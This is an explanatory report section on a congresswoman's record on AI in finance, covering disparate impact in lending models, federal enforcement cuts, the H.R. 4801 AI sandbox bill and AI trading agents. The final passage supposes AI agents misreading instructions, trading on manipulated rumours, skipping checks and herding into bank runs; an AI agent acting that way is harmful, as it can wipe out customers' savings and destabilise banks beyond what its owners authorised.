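The finance chapter of the House AI Task Force's report takes a similar approach. It recommends that Congress help regulators gain expertise in AI, keep consumer and investor protections in place, and avoid rules that stop small firms from using the technology. It also suggests that Congress "consider the merits" of regulatory sandboxes. Pettersen publicly praised the report, so it is somewhat better evidence of her views than the staff report, though an opponent of sandboxes could also accept that wording.

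### How a model can discriminate without seeing race

Lawyers speak of a disparate impact when a neutral-looking practice harms a legally protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model isn't given anyone's race, but it uses addresses and marks down applicants who live in areas where past borrowers defaulted more often. Of the applicants, 200 from group A and 600 from group B live in those areas. The model approves 40% of applicants from those areas and 80% of applicants from everywhere else.

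| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Living in marked areas | 200 | 600 |
| Approved from marked areas (40%) | 80 | 240 |
| Approved from other areas (80%) | 640 | 320 |
| All approved | 720 (72%) | 560 (56%) |

The model treats neighbours alike regardless of group, but group B's approval rate is only 78% of group A's. Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign.

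The gap alone does not make the lender liable. In a typical disparate impact case, the lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The other side can still win by showing that a different practice would meet that need with less harm. Suppose the lender could replace addresses with records of rent payments and predict defaults just as well, while approving 70% of group A and 64% of group B. It would have difficulty defending the original model. AI makes this last step more important because a lender can now easily build and compare hundreds of versions of a model, and some may be about equally accurate with a much smaller gap in approval rates.

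A serious counterargument is that lenders who fear lawsuits over statistical gaps may adjust their models to produce equal approval rates, which can mean treating individuals differently by race or lending to people who will struggle to repay. The Trump administration has made the concern about treating individuals differently by race central to its policy.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact at the banks it supervises. In November the CFPB proposed removing the concept from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, saying the act does not authorise it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but a model like the one in the example involves no intent.

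The agencies cannot abolish the rule for mortgages on their own. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so a rejected home buyer can still sue. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also covers car loans and credit cards, allows them. Private lawsuits are a poor replacement for bank examiners, because an examiner can demand a lender's model and its data on every applicant, while a rejected borrower knows little more than the reasons the lender gave her.

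These changes make Pettersen's vote in January 2026 harder to interpret. The resolution calls for enforcing "existing laws" but leaves open whether those laws ban disparate impact. Republicans who think they don't and Democrats who think they do could both vote for it, which may be how it won all 54 votes. Pettersen has taken no recorded position on the change in enforcement.

The CFPB has also lost much of its capacity. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and a federal judge blocked the dismissals within days. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve each year by nearly half, from 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. The cut was part of that year's large tax and spending law, which also reduced Medicaid. Pettersen and every other House Democrat voted against the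 law, and she would surely have opposed it even if it had left the CFPB alone.

### Should regulators waive rules for AI experiments?

The committee's main fight over supervising AI has been about H.R. 4801, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Hill, the committee's chairman, introduced it in July 2025 to create "AI Innovation Labs" at the financial regulators. Its stated purpose is to let firms experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions".

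A firm would first apply to its regulator. According to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), the application would have to name the regulations or statutes the firm wants waived or modified and propose another way of complying. If the regulator approved, the firm could run its test under the agreed terms and would have to report its findings, according to an account by the debt collectors' trade group ACA International, printed in Mass Insider (2026).

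A lender might have a new model that predicts default well but gives rejected applicants reasons too vague to satisfy the law. It could ask its regulator to relax that requirement for a year and offer to have a loan officer review every rejection. The trial would show the regulator whether the model works and the lender whether it could ever use it. But some applicants would meanwhile lose a right they have today, perhaps without knowing it.

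Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who co-leads the bill, argued in a House Financial Services Committee release that the labs would give regulators "a safe and structured way" to engage with new technology. The labs might also reduce bias. A lender that tests its own model for unequal results creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against it, so some lenders may avoid testing for fear of being sued. Protection from enforcement during a test would remove some of that fear.

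Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that favours stricter regulation, sees the bill as a gift to large banks and technology companies. Woodall (2026), in *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation*, said it would let firms "run AI experiments on people" without following civil rights, consumer protection and bank stability rules. His phrase "free pass" overstates this, since a firm would need its regulator's approval and would have to offer a substitute for the rule. His objection is stronger if the regulator is weak, because the safety of a waiver depends on how well the agency checks the substitute. An agency that has lost staff or stopped looking for disparate impact might not notice when a test goes wrong.

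Supporters of labs often say that existing, technology-neutral rules are enough for AI. That position is not fully consistent with H.R. 4801. Under a technology-neutral rule, a lender has the same duties to an applicant whether it uses AI or a paper scorecard, but a lab would offer relief only to the lender that uses AI. The bill's opponents are closer to technology neutrality on this point, though many also want new rules for AI.

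The committee approved H.R. 4801 by 33–19 on May 13, 2026. ACA International described the support as strongly bipartisan, but most Democrats probably voted no. Congress Docket gives the total without names, so it does not show how Pettersen voted. At the January markup the committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats. If every Republican voted for the bill in May, at least three Democrats did too. Two were presumably Torres and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whom the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026) lists as sponsors along with Hill and Steil, which leaves at least one other Democrat unidentified.

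Pettersen is not a sponsor, and on party numbers alone she more likely voted no than yes, but this is only a guess. She could plausibly be the third Democrat who voted yes, because she often works with Republicans on financial bills and praised a task force report that was open to sandboxes. The committee also amended the bill before sending it to the full House, and the totals don't show how she voted on the amendments.

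### AI agents

Regulators have less basis for judging AI that takes actions itself. An AI agent can move money or place trades with little human direction, and it is hard to test in advance because it may reach the same goal by different steps each time. Bank supervisors' model risk guidance, which dates from 2011, describes how they expect banks to build, test and monitor models. The guidance they issued in 2026 does not cover AI agents. Banks remain responsible for what their agents do, but they have no agreed standard for showing that an agent is safe enough to use. Pettersen has taken no recorded position on the omission.

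Investors can already connect outside AI agents to their brokerage accounts. On June 23, 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) led a letter from Democrats on the committee to Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor at the SEC, about agents that trade for ordinary investors. Brokers warn in their disclosures that they do not supervise or audit these agents. The signers asked whether the broker, the company that developed the agent, or the customer is responsible if an agent misreads an instruction and loses the customer's savings.

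The letter contains 13 questions for the SEC, with answers due by July 31. Several are about a broker's duties, including whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligation to act in the customer's best interest. Others are about when an agent or its developer would have to register with the SEC, and whether the commission has the legal powers it needs. The signers also urged Atkins to return to the issues in the 2023 draft rule on predictive data analytics, which the SEC withdrew in June 2025.

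Pettersen did not sign the Democratic lawmakers' letter to the SEC on the responsibilities of broker-dealers and AI developers. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight signers, but the letter has seven names, and hers is not among them. A missing signature is weak evidence of her position, because a member may decline a letter, miss it, or never receive it. Its absence is still a little surprising, because one of the letter's 13 questions asks whether the SEC has considered agents that act on manipulated information or social media rumours. Pettersen had raised a closely related danger with Gensler when she described the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. An agent built to react first might skip the check that a person may make before selling on such a picture.

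The signers also feared that agents trained on similar data would trade alike and make market swings worse. The same herding could cause a bank run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day after worries about the bank spread. They needed hours to read the news and decide to act. Agents that control their owners' cash could respond to a rumour within seconds, before the bank or its supervisors could correct it. Federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000, so most households would have little reason to withdraw their money. The risk is greatest at banks with many large business accounts.

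Pettersen has taken no recorded position on AI agents or on AI-driven bank runs. State attorneys general issued their own warning about AI agents in September 2026, but members of Congress did not sign it, so the absence of her name is not evidence of her views.
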